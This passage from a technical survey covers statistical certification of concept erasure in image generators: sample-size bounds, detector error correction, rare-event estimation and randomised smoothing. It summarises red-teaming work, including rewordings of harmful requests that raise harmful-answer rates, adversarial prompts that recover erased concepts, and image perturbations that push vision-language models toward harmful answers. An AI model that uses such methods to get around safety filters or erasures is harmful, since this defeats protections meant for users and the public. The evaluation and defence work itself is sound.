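Hoeffding's margin is the same for every observed rate, so it has to be wide enough for a true rate of 50%, where counts vary most from sample to sample. With 500 hits in 1,000 images, the exact bound is 53% and Hoeffding's is 54%. Near zero, counts vary much less, and Hoeffding's margin is far too wide. The third row uses the sample size of Mansi and colleagues, who rely on Hoeffding's inequality. If all 12,270 images were clean, the exact bound would be about 33 times lower than Hoeffding's.

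Certifying a rate of at most one in a million at 95% confidence with the exact method takes about three million images, none of which show the concept. At one image per second, that is 35 days on a single machine. If one image shows the concept, the same bound needs about 4.7 million images in total. A Hoeffding margin of one in a million would take 1.5 trillion images.

At ten million images a day, a leak rate of one in a million still allows about 3,650 leaks a year. A sample of $n$ clean test images limits the expected number of leaks among $m$ later images to about $3m/n$. To get that limit below one, an auditor needs about three times as many clean test images as the generator will produce over its whole deployment.

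These bounds also assume a single test with a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of an erasure, all of which leak 0.1% of the time, and tests each on 3,000 images. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no leaks, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer could correct for this by dividing $\delta$ by 20, which roughly doubles the number of images needed per version.

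Stopping a test as soon as the results look good enough causes a similar problem. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, use a wider version of Hoeffding's margin that remains valid whenever the auditor stops. They measured how well Stable Diffusion tolerates random typing errors, and stopped once they could show that at least 80% of the misspelled prompts left the images essentially unchanged. In one case they needed 78 misspellings, where an auditor with a fixed plan might have budgeted for 200. After $n$ trials, with natural logarithms except where marked, their margin is

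$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\log(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \tfrac{1}{1.8}\log(24/\delta)}{n}}$$

For 12,270 images at 99.6% confidence this comes to 2.5%, compared with 1.5% for a fixed sample.

### Many images from few prompts

Suppose an auditor draws 600 prompts from $\mathcal{D}$, generates 20 images from each and finds no zebra. Only the 600 prompts, not the 12,000 images, are independent draws, because images from the same prompt share whatever makes that prompt safe or leaky. With 600 draws, the zero-hit formula gives 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$ would produce a zebra in such a test. Since no prompt can leak more than 100% of the time, the average leakage is also at most 0.5%. Generating 2,000 images from each prompt would help to catch prompts that leak rarely, but the 0.5% bound would not change if the auditor still found no zebra.

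Treating images from the same prompt as independent can lead to a false certificate. Suppose 0.4% of prompts always produce a zebra and the rest never do. The chance that 600 random prompts include none of the zebra-producing ones is $0.996^{600}$, or about 9%. When this happens, an auditor who spreads 12,270 images over the 600 prompts finds no zebras and certifies leakage of at most 0.045% with 99.6% confidence. The true leakage is about nine times higher. The method therefore gives a false certificate in about 9% of audits, although its stated confidence permits at most 0.4%.

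Mansi and colleagues generate their images from 600 prompts per concept by shifting each prompt's embedding many times. They argue that Hoeffding's inequality requires independent trials but not distinct prompts. This is correct for leakage averaged over those 600 prompts and their variants, but the result doesn't extend to prompts outside that list.

Small changes in wording can have a large effect, at least in language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model rewrote 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to craft an attack, and the researchers estimated how often each version would get a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for the worst rewording it was 19%. Generating twenty more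 images from the same prompt would not reveal such a difference, so for a given number of images it is best to use a new prompt for each.

If an auditor has only clustered data and some prompts leak, the exact binomial bound no longer fits, because each prompt yields a fraction. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to these fractions with $n = 600$, and its margin at 95% confidence is 5 percentage points. A cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole clusters at random with replacement and recalculates the rate thousands of times, is usually tighter. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this method to pairs of peer reviews, grouped by the paper under review. The bootstrap can't certify absence, because if no prompt leaked, every resample is also clean and the interval shrinks to zero.

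### Detector errors

Few auditors can look at three million images, so a detector does most of the counting. Its errors distort the count just as they distort an attack success rate. If $q_1$ is the detector's sensitivity (its true-positive rate), $q_0$ its specificity (one minus its false-alarm rate) and $a$ the apparent rate, meaning the share of all images that it flags, then $a = q_1 L + (1-q_0)(1-L)$. Solving for the true leakage gives

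$$L = \frac{a + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which comes from the study of imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for evaluations in which one language model grades another's answers.

Suppose a generator leaks zebras in 0.1% of its images, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. Among 100,000 images, the detector flags 90 of the 100 that contain zebras and 999 of the 99,900 that don't. The apparent leakage rate is 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true rate, and about 11 in 12 flags are false. If the true rate doubled, the apparent rate would rise only to 1.18%.

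The formula recovers the true 0.1% if the auditor knows the error rates exactly. If the auditor believes that the false-alarm rate is 1.1% when it is really 1.0%, the corrected leakage comes out below zero. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 clean images with human labels. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate, for $n$ test images and human labels on $m_0$ clean images and $m_1$ images with the concept:

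$$\text{Var}(\hat{L}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n} + (1-L)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + L^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

When leakage is low, the middle term dominates. With 1,000 labelled clean images, the standard error in the zebra example is about 0.35 percentage points, or 3.5 times the leakage. Generating more test images barely reduces this error.

Published evaluations have run into these limits. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates on one dataset fell below zero, because the specificity estimate was based on three labelled items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the apparent rate is below its classifier's false-alarm rate of 3.2% (three errors in 94 cases). Zero is a reasonable estimate in that case but not an upper bound, because those counts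 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

A detector can also fail in the opposite way, by flagging nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an automated judge found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. When the apparent rate is zero, the correction can't give a positive estimate, whatever the detector's sensitivity.

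For an upper bound, only missed leaks are dangerous. False alarms raise the apparent rate and make the bound looser, but it remains valid. Since $a \ge q_1 L$, it follows that

$$L \le \frac{a}{q_1}$$

An auditor can therefore use this inequality without knowing the specificity. If the detector flags none of three million images and its sensitivity is at least 50%, leakage is at most about two in a million at 95% confidence. If the detector flags some images, people can check each one and discard the false alarms. The auditor also needs a lower confidence limit for the sensitivity, and has to divide $\delta$ between that limit and the bound on $a$.

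### Adding a small human-labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine predictions with a few human labels and obtain valid confidence intervals without any assumption about the quality of the predictions. For leakage, let $a_N$ be the detector's rate on $N$ unlabelled images. On a further $m$ images, let $y_j$ be the human label and $d_j$ the detector's verdict. The estimate is

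$$\hat{L} = a_N + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (y_j - d_j)$$

The second term measures the detector's average error and removes it. Both samples must come from the same distribution, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes in applying the method to survey answers.

In the zebra example, suppose people label 2,000 random images and find two zebras, while the detector flags 22 of the same images. The estimate is 1.09% plus 0.10% minus 1.10%, or 0.09%. Its standard error is about 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for the human labels alone, so in this case the detector makes the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) presents a refinement that prevents this by giving the predictions an adjustable weight $\lambda$. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

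$$\hat{L} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(a_N - a_m)$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the rate in the human labels and $a_m$ is the detector's rate on those same images. With $\lambda = 0$ this ignores the detector, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the original method. The best weight in the zebra example is about 0.08, which reduces the standard error by only 4% compared with the labels alone. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would reduce it by more than half. In Fiedler's simulations of automated marking, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value about 95% of the time even when the marker was poor.

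The usual intervals of this kind treat averages as approximately normal, which is unsafe when the labelled sample contains two leaks or fewer. An exact bound computed from the human labels is then safer. If people find no zebra in $m$ random images, that bound is about $3/m$, and a detector can improve on it only if the auditor has separate evidence of how rarely the detector misses a zebra. Without such evidence, certifying a leak rate of at most one in a million requires about three million human labels, which is about two years of full-time work for one person at five seconds per image. For some material, the law forbids making the images at all.

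### Why the labels must come from the erased generator

Measuring the detector's errors only on the original generator, which produces zebras on request, is convenient but can underestimate leakage. A detector that recognises 95% of complete zebras might recognise only 40% of what leaks from an edited generator, such as a striped flank behind a tree. If people confirm flagged leaks in 0.1% of the images, the leakage corrected for missed cases is 0.105% at 95% sensitivity and 0.25% at 40%.

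Fiedler found differences of this kind when language models marked other models' answers, measured by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect marker. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 when marking Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 when marking Qwen 2.5's. In one comparison of Gemma and Qwen, a correction using error rates from only one of them gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The mistake grows in proportion to $1/J$, so it is worst for weak detectors. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the concept becomes more or less common, but only if the detector's errors depend only on whether the concept is present. Changing the generator can easily break that condition.

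Estimating the detector's sensitivity is harder when the erasure works well, because there are fewer leaks to test it on. At a leakage rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 images contains only about one. The auditor can collect more by attacking the erased generator with adversarial prompts, but those leaks may look different from ordinary ones. Any certificate that uses them assumes that the detector misses both kinds equally often.

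### Probabilities too small to sample

Direct sampling becomes impractical when the leakage rate is somewhere below one in a million. Researchers have developed other methods for such rates, mostly for language models, and each uses an assumption in place of some of the samples that direct sampling would need.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the rare event more common than the true distribution $p$ does, and then corrects for the difference:

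$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[E] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}_E(x)\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_E(x)$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If $q$ makes an input 1,000 times as likely, a hit on that input is weighted by 1/1,000. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ can sample every input that causes the event. But a finite sample may miss an important group of these inputs, and the estimate may then be much too low.

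Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this with a method they call activation extrapolation. They used small language models with one to four layers and estimated how often random text would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. They used about four billion samples per case to establish the true probabilities, which lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could run the model up to 65,536 times.

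The paper's main extrapolation method splits each internal activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different runs. This turns $n$ real samples into $n^2$ synthetic ones, enough to estimate probabilities as small as one in a billion. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. A simpler version assumes that the gap between the chosen word piece and the top prediction follows a Gaussian distribution. Importance sampling was the most accurate overall, and the Gaussian version was barely better than guessing a constant.

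In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test but scored the errors differently. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no example and returned zero, while the recombination method's estimates were too high. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, much as a one-in-a-million chance is six successive one-in-ten chances. It assumes a particular shape for the distribution of activations, and where the real distribution had a different tail, some of its estimates were far too low. When the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, as it should in a safety audit, the recombination method did better because of its upward bias.

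Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They pushed a model's internal activations towards harmful answers, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method might suit an image generator, because its starting noise has a known density, which would make the weights easy to calculate. An auditor could also mix in a fixed share of ordinary samples to stop any weight from becoming too large. That would allow a true upper bound. For leaks that the altered model never produces, however, the bound would be no better than $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of ordinary samples.

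Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst prompt in a large deployment from a small test. They measure the probability $p_i$ that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score

$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$$

They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 leaks 0.01% of the time and the worst in 1,000 leaks 0.1%, the line predicts about 0.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

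In Jones and colleagues' tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the test sets and drew on the same kind of prompts. For most of these tests, they could read the probability of a specific answer directly from the language model, but an auditor of an image generator would have to estimate each $p_i$ from many images.

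None of these methods gives a certificate, because the confidence level would cover the random sampling but not the chance that the assumption is false. Suppose an edit removes zebras from every ordinary prompt but fails on the scientific name *Equus quagga*, which appears in one request in a million. A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not include the name. The ten highest scores might lie on a perfect line and lead to a forecast of very low leakage, even though anyone who typed the name would get a zebra every time.

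## Randomised smoothing, from classifiers to generators

Sampling gives no information about untested prompts, because a generator may produce a completely different picture from a slightly different embedding. Randomised smoothing addresses this by adding random noise to the prompt embedding before each image is generated. The chance of a zebra is then an average over many embeddings. This average changes only gradually from one prompt to the next, so measuring it at one prompt gives an upper limit for all nearby prompts. Researchers developed the technique for image classifiers, and the proof needs only small changes to work for generators.

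### The theorem for classifiers

A classifier may label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy with changes too small for a person to see. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a limit on such failures. They start with any classifier $f$, which assigns an input $x$ to a class, and build a smoothed classifier $\hat f$ from it:

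$$\hat f(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn separately for each number in the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that $f$ chooses most often for noisy copies of $x$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then $\hat f$ returns the same class for every input closer to $x$ than

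$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Distance here is straight-line distance. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi(-2.33)$ is about 1%, so $\Phi^{-1}(1\%)$ is about $-2.33$. If $f$ labels 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph "zebra" and the other 1% "horse", the radius is about $2.33\sigma$.

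Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, but the theorem still holds with a lower bound on $p_A$ and an upper bound on $p_B$, which an auditor can get by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and a confidence level of 99.9%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, this took 110 seconds per image. Some of their results:

| Certified radius | Noise level σ | Correct and certified | Correct with no attack |
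|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker could change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate even without an attack.

The theorem holds for any $f$, regardless of its size and even if it is random. It is also tight, meaning that $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

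### From labels to leakage

We can apply the result to a generator by asking "does the image show a zebra?" instead of "which class?" This is a legitimate use of the method, since *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) presents smoothing as an operation on any function with a yes-or-no output, whatever its inputs. A generator's output is random, so each embedding $x$ has a leakage probability $p(x)$ between 0 and 1.

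A smoothed generator adds fresh noise $\varepsilon$ to the embedding before each image. With $g$ for the generator, $\xi$ for the sampler's own noise and $O$ for the oracle, its leakage probability is

$$h(x) = \Pr_{\varepsilon,\xi}\big[O(g(x+\varepsilon,\xi)) = 1\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[p(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved a lemma that covers this case, because it holds for the smoothed version of any function with values between 0 and 1. It limits how fast $\Phi^{-1}(h(x))$ can change in either direction. For the absence of a concept only increases matter, so the useful half is

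$$h(x+d) \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(h(x)\big) + \frac{\|d\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $d$ is any shift of the embedding and $\|d\|$ its length. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose a direction $u$ of length 1. The rate at which $h$ rises in that direction is $\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[\,p(x+\sigma Z)\,(Z\cdot u)\,]$, where $Z$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Leaks on the far side of $x$ increase this rate, and leaks on the near side reduce it.
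2. Hold the average leakage $h(x)$ fixed and ask which arrangement of leaks makes the rate as large as possible. The answer is a flat boundary at right angles to $u$, with a zebra every time beyond it and never before it. In any other arrangement, moving some of the leakage further along $u$ would increase the rate.
3. For the flat boundary, the rate is $\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(h(x))\big)$, where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve.
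4. By the chain rule, the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(h)$ is the slope of $h$ divided by $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(h))$. It is therefore at most $1/\sigma$. Adding this up along the straight line from $x$ to $x+d$ gives the bound.

The flat boundary reaches the bound exactly, so no sharper bound can follow from $h(x)$ alone. In real generators, the boundary between zebras and everything else is probably not so simple. Their leakage may rise more slowly as a result, but someone would have to prove this before a certificate could use it.

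A smoothed classifier has to return one label, so it classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. When Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies per image, their ImageNet classifier abstained 12% of the time because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained 1% of the time. A generator needs no vote because its output can vary from one run to the next. The sampler already draws a new $\xi$ for each image, so the operator only has to draw $\varepsilon$ as well. An image made this way shows a zebra with probability exactly $h(x)$, which is the quantity in the bound. Running the smoothed generator therefore takes practically the same compute as running the original, and only the audit requires thousands of images.

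### How far a clean test reaches

Suppose an auditor makes 10,000 images from one prompt, with new noise of both kinds each time, and none of them shows a zebra. At 99.9% confidence, the exact zero-hit bound puts $h(x)$ at no more than 0.069%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.069\%)$ is about $-3.20$, the leakage at other embeddings is at most:

- $\Phi(-2.20)$, or 1.4%, at a distance of $\sigma$
- $\Phi(-1.20)$, or 11.5%, at $2\sigma$
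- $\Phi(-0.20)$, or 42%, at $3\sigma$

These worst-case bounds hold for every embedding within the stated distance, including any that an attacker finds by optimisation. The 99.9% confidence applies to all of these embeddings at once, because only the estimate at the centre depends on random sampling.

Salman and colleagues also give a simpler bound, in which $h$ can rise by at most about $0.80\,\|d\|/\sigma$. This bound is much looser than the full lemma when leakage is low. At a distance of $\sigma$, it allows leakage of 80%, compared with 1.4% under the full lemma.

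An operator will usually start from a limit $B$ on leakage and ask how far it holds. If $\bar h$ is the upper bound at the centre, the radius is

$$r = \sigma\Big(\Phi^{-1}(B) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar h)\Big)$$

For a limit of 1% and 10,000 clean images, this comes to $0.87\sigma$. The next table compares that limit with one of 50%, which is all that a two-class classifier needs to keep its majority:

| Clean images | Upper bound on h at the centre | Radius for a 50% limit | Radius for a 1% limit |
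|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7% | 1.50σ | none |
| 1,000 | 0.69% | 2.46σ | 0.14σ |
| 10,000 | 0.069% | 3.20σ | 0.87σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00069% | 4.35σ | 2.02σ |

Results for classifiers therefore make the method look stronger than it is for concept erasure. A leakage of 42% at $3\sigma$ would leave a classifier's label unchanged, but no operator would accept that rate of forbidden images. With fewer than 688 clean images, the auditor can't certify a 1% limit even for the prompt under test.

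The radius grows very slowly with the number of images. A million clean images take 100 times the work of 10,000 but extend the radius from $0.87\sigma$ to only $2.02\sigma$. A billion would extend it to about $3.35\sigma$. A few leaks reduce the radius more than this slow growth suggests. With 10 zebras in 10,000 images, the bound at the centre rises to 0.24% and the radius falls to $0.49\sigma$.

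### The smoothed generator and the original

The certificate covers only the generator with added noise, which can behave very differently from the generator without it at the same prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents a prompt by 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers in total. If the operator adds noise of size $\sigma$ to every number, the noise vector has a length of about $243\sigma$, some 280 times the certified radius of $0.87\sigma$, so in practice the noisy embedding never lands near the original. An unsmoothed generator could draw a zebra every time from the exact embedding of "zebra", and from everything within a distance of $\sigma$, while the auditor's 10,000 images from noisy embeddings contained no zebras.

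The obvious response is to deploy the smoothed generator. This is easy for a company that runs the model on its own computers, since it only has to add a line of code between the text encoder and the denoising network. The company must also choose the noise itself, because a user who could supply a particular $\varepsilon$ would be choosing the embedding directly. This response doesn't work for a generator with published weights, because anyone who downloads it can delete the added line.

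To learn about the unsmoothed generator, the auditor would have to assume something about how smoothly it behaves. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof about the side effects of erasure which assumes that a concept's probability changes by at most a constant $L$ times the change in the network's internal activations. The paper estimates $L$ by trying natural variations of prompts, but this estimate may miss a sharp jump at an unnatural prompt, where an attacker would look. Smoothing provides a comparable limit for changes to the embedding, with no need to estimate $L$.

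### What the noise does to other prompts

Noise that hides zebras will also hide horses, hats and the number of people in a picture. In the classifier experiments, accuracy without any attack fell from 67% to 44% as $\sigma$ rose from 0.25 to 1. Cohen and colleagues limited this drop in accuracy by training their classifiers on noisy images, since a network trained only on clean images may not recognise anything in a noisy one.

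Developers could train a generator under noise in the same way. *FPAN* (2025) describes adding strong noise to some of the word embeddings during training so that the generator copies fewer of its training images. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports that adding noise to prompt embeddings during fine-tuning made images between 3% and 15% more diverse and raised the fine-tuning reward by 11%. Adding noise only at generation time did not noticeably increase diversity. These experiments show that training with noisy prompts is feasible, though neither measured leakage. However, a generator that has learned to recognise a horse behind the noise may have learned to recognise a zebra too, so the developer would have to erase the zebra under the same noise and audit the result.

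Training can't remove the blur altogether, since the smoothness lemma applies to permitted concepts as well. Suppose the operator wants the smoothed generator to draw a horse at least 90% of the time for "a photo of a horse" and at most 1% of the time for "a photo of a donkey". By the lemma, the two embeddings must be at least

$$\sigma\Big(\Phi^{-1}(0.90) - \Phi^{-1}(0.01)\Big) \approx 3.61\,\sigma$$

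apart. This sets a ceiling on $\sigma$, however good the network is. At that ceiling, the radius from 10,000 clean images is $0.87/3.61$, or slightly less than a quarter of the distance between "horse" and "donkey". A million clean images would take it to 56%. If two permitted prompts lie closer together than these, the ceiling is lower still, which is a serious problem when a single word separates a permitted combination from a forbidden one.

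Wang and colleagues found evidence that related concepts lie close together inside a generator. They measured how much of a concept's region in the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4 overlaps with the regions of neighbouring concepts. The overlap was 89% for dogs, 81% for horses and 27% for castles. They also prove that, under their assumptions, any erasure that holds for all prompts must disturb other concepts in proportion to this overlap.

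Their measurements on existing erasure methods fit the pattern. With STEREO, indirect prompts, such as "a jockey at the racetrack" for a horse, recovered the erased concept in only 3.5% of cases, averaged over five concepts, but the average score for preserving neighbouring concepts was 18 out of 100. That score was 32 when the erased concept was a castle and 2 when it was a dog. SEOT had an average preservation score of 85, but indirect prompts recovered the erased concept in 24.5% of cases. None of these methods uses smoothing, and the overlap concerns activations inside the network, so the figures don't translate into a value of $\sigma$. They do suggest that an erasure strong enough to keep $h$ low around "horse" would often damage the generator's images of donkeys even before the operator adds noise.

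### Covering more than one prompt

Each test certifies a ball around one prompt. Someone who wants a bound for a larger region has to cover it with balls, and the number of balls grows exponentially with the dimension. To cover a ball of radius $\rho$ in $k$ dimensions with balls of radius $r$, an auditor needs at least

$$N \ge \left(\frac{\rho}{r}\right)^{k}$$

of them, because the volume of a ball is proportional to the $k$-th power of its radius. Even if the region is only twice as wide as a certified ball, ten dimensions require at least 1,024 balls and 100 dimensions at least $10^{30}$. For the 59,136 dimensions of a Stable Diffusion prompt, the minimum is a number with 17,802 digits.

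The repeated testing is less of a problem. Keeping 99.9% confidence over all 1,024 balls roughly doubles the number of images per ball, for a total of about 20 million images, or eight months at one image per second. The job is therefore slow but possible in ten dimensions, and infeasible in 100.

Smoothing helps with the worst kind of hidden failure, where an unsmoothed generator could leak every time in a tiny pocket of embeddings but stay clean everywhere around it. If an embedding leaks 10% of the time in a smoothed generator, every embedding within a distance of $\sigma$ must leak at least 1.1% of the time, since $\Phi(-1.28-1)$ is about 1.1%. The pocket must therefore extend at least $\sigma$ in every direction. But random tests spread over a much wider region of ten or more dimensions would still almost never land in a pocket of that size.

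The operator could avoid this problem by choosing a few directions in embedding space that matter for the concept, as Mansi and colleagues do when they define their set of embeddings, and adding noise only along those. The lemma still holds within those directions, and the number of balls depends only on how many directions there are. The noise is also much shorter, about $3.2\sigma$ in ten directions compared with $243\sigma$ in all of them. Two permitted concepts may then be close together along the noisy directions and remain distinct, provided they differ in the others. However, the certificate does not cover an attacker who moves the embedding in any other direction.

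Another option is to certify a finite list, such as the thousand most common prompts that mention zebras. This avoids the covering problem but guarantees nothing about the space between the balls. Ordinary sampling would have been enough for the listed prompts themselves. Smoothing extends the guarantee to their immediate surroundings, and how useful that is depends on whether realistic changes of wording move an embedding by less than about $\sigma$.

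### Detector errors in a smoothed certificate

As in plain sampling, the auditor corrects for zebras that the detector misses by dividing the bound on flagged images by the detector's sensitivity $q_1$. With 10,000 images, no flags and a sensitivity of 50%, the bound at the centre doubles to 0.14%, and the radius for a 1% limit falls from $0.87\sigma$ to $0.67\sigma$. The radius depends only weakly on $\bar h$, so even a mediocre detector reduces it only moderately if the auditor knows the detector's sensitivity.

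The auditor should correct the estimate at the centre before applying the lemma, because the detector's sensitivity then has to be right only for noisy images from the tested prompt. Applying the lemma first, to the share of flagged images, would give a valid bound on flags throughout the ball. But turning that into a bound on zebras would require the detector's sensitivity at every embedding in the ball, including those an attacker might choose because the detector fails there.

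The auditor also has to measure the sensitivity on images from the smoothed generator, because the added noise may change what a leaked zebra looks like.

### The nearest published work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a certificate of concept erasure that works by smoothing prompts. In September, Mansi and colleagues listed randomised smoothing among several kinds of certificate that nobody had applied to adversarial prompts for erased generators. Their method samples embeddings around a prompt, but their generator adds no noise when it is used, so the lemma does not extend the result to embeddings they did not sample. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) smooths text and images together, but for a safety classifier that judges prompts.

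The closest precedent for replacing a class label with a verdict on generated content is a study of vision-language models, which take an image and text and return a written answer. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined whether an attacker could make such a model answer a harmful request by altering the accompanying image. They kept the request fixed, added different Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and collected the answers. A second language model judged each answer harmful or harmless. If most were harmless, the radius for classifiers applied directly.

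In the experiment, LLaVA 1.6 answered the requests, Gemma 2 judged the answers, and the noise level was 0.5. The main aim was to reduce the number of noisy images sampled. On average, 100 images gave about 60% of the radius that 1,000 gave, and half of the radius that 10,000 gave. Certification on four graphics processors took 2.8 seconds with 100 images and 38 seconds with 1,000. One of the requests examined closely could not be certified at any radius because LLaVA mostly gave harmful answers.

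The saving comes from the 50% threshold and would not apply under a strict leakage limit. In the table of radii above, with a 50% limit, 100 clean samples also give 61% of the radius from 1,000 samples and 47% of the radius from 10,000. With a 1% limit, they give no radius.

Seferis and colleagues also prove that the judge's mistakes can only make the certified radius smaller, as long as the judge is wrong less than half of the time. Their proof assumes that the judge mistakes harmful answers for harmless ones exactly as often as the reverse, and the result fails without that assumption. Suppose 60% of the answers are harmless, and the judge misses half of the harmful ones but never flags a harmless one. It is wrong on 20% of all answers and labels 80% of them harmless, so the certified radius would be $0.84\sigma$ instead of the correct $0.25\sigma$. Detectors of erased concepts may well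 miss a concept more often than they falsely detect it, so the one-sided correction with $q_1$ is safer.

Their experiments cover only changes to the image. They mention that one could add Gaussian noise to text in embedding space, but leave the design of noisy prompts as an open problem.

In ProTIP (2024), Zhang and colleagues do test how text-to-image generators respond to changes in prompts, in this case random typing errors. For each misspelled prompt, they generate a batch of images and score how well each one matches the original prompt. They then use a statistical test to compare these scores with those of images from the correct spelling. To save computing time, they run the test in up to five stages and stop as soon as the answer seems clear. For one prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, they judged 347 of 400 misspellings harmless, 246 of them at the first stage.

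ProTIP adds no noise to the generator in use, and its result is an average over random typing errors, so it gives no guarantee against a misspelling chosen by an attacker. It also measures stability, not absence, so a generator that draws a zebra for every spelling of "zebra" counts as stable. The test treats a misspelling as harmless when it finds no difference, but it can easily miss a small difference in a small batch of images.

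The only published certificate based on smoothing a text-to-image generator protects a watermark. In *Cert-LAS*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) add noise to the model's weights rather than the prompt. The method is meant to let a developer prove that someone has stolen a generator, even if the thief has altered it. They train Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that its pictures of cats or dogs look normal to people but lead a private classifier to a wrong answer, which serves as the watermark. To check a suspicious model, a verifier adds random noise to its weights many times, generates images and counts how often the classifier gives that answer. Layers that change most during ordinary fine-tuning receive more noise.

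Their theorem uses the lower half of the smoothness lemma. The watermark's rate cannot fall too quickly as the weights change, so within a certain radius it stays above the level needed for proof. At the lowest of three noise levels, verification succeeded every time, with a certified radius of 1.48 in units scaled to the noise in each layer. At the highest, the success rate was 84.7% and the radius 1.43. With the same total noise spread evenly over the layers, the success rate was 81.2% at the lowest level and 38.5% at the highest, where the radius was zero.

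The upper half of the lemma would similarly guarantee that an erased concept stays rare when someone changes the weights slightly. The mathematics would be the same, but the guarantee would be much harder to use. In an ownership check, the verifier has a copy of the model and adds the noise, so the thief doesn't need to cooperate. But the person running an erased generator may want the forbidden image, and would then have no reason to add noise.

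## Which changes a certificate can cover

A user of an online image service may control only the words of the prompt. Editing tools also accept a picture, some programs accept an embedding or a starting latent, and anyone who has downloaded a generator can alter its weights. A certificate holds only for a specified set of changes, called the perturbation set, and each of these kinds of access needs its own. A low bound for one set does not imply a low bound for another, and existing erasures fail very differently depending on the kind of input.

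### The same erasure under different inputs
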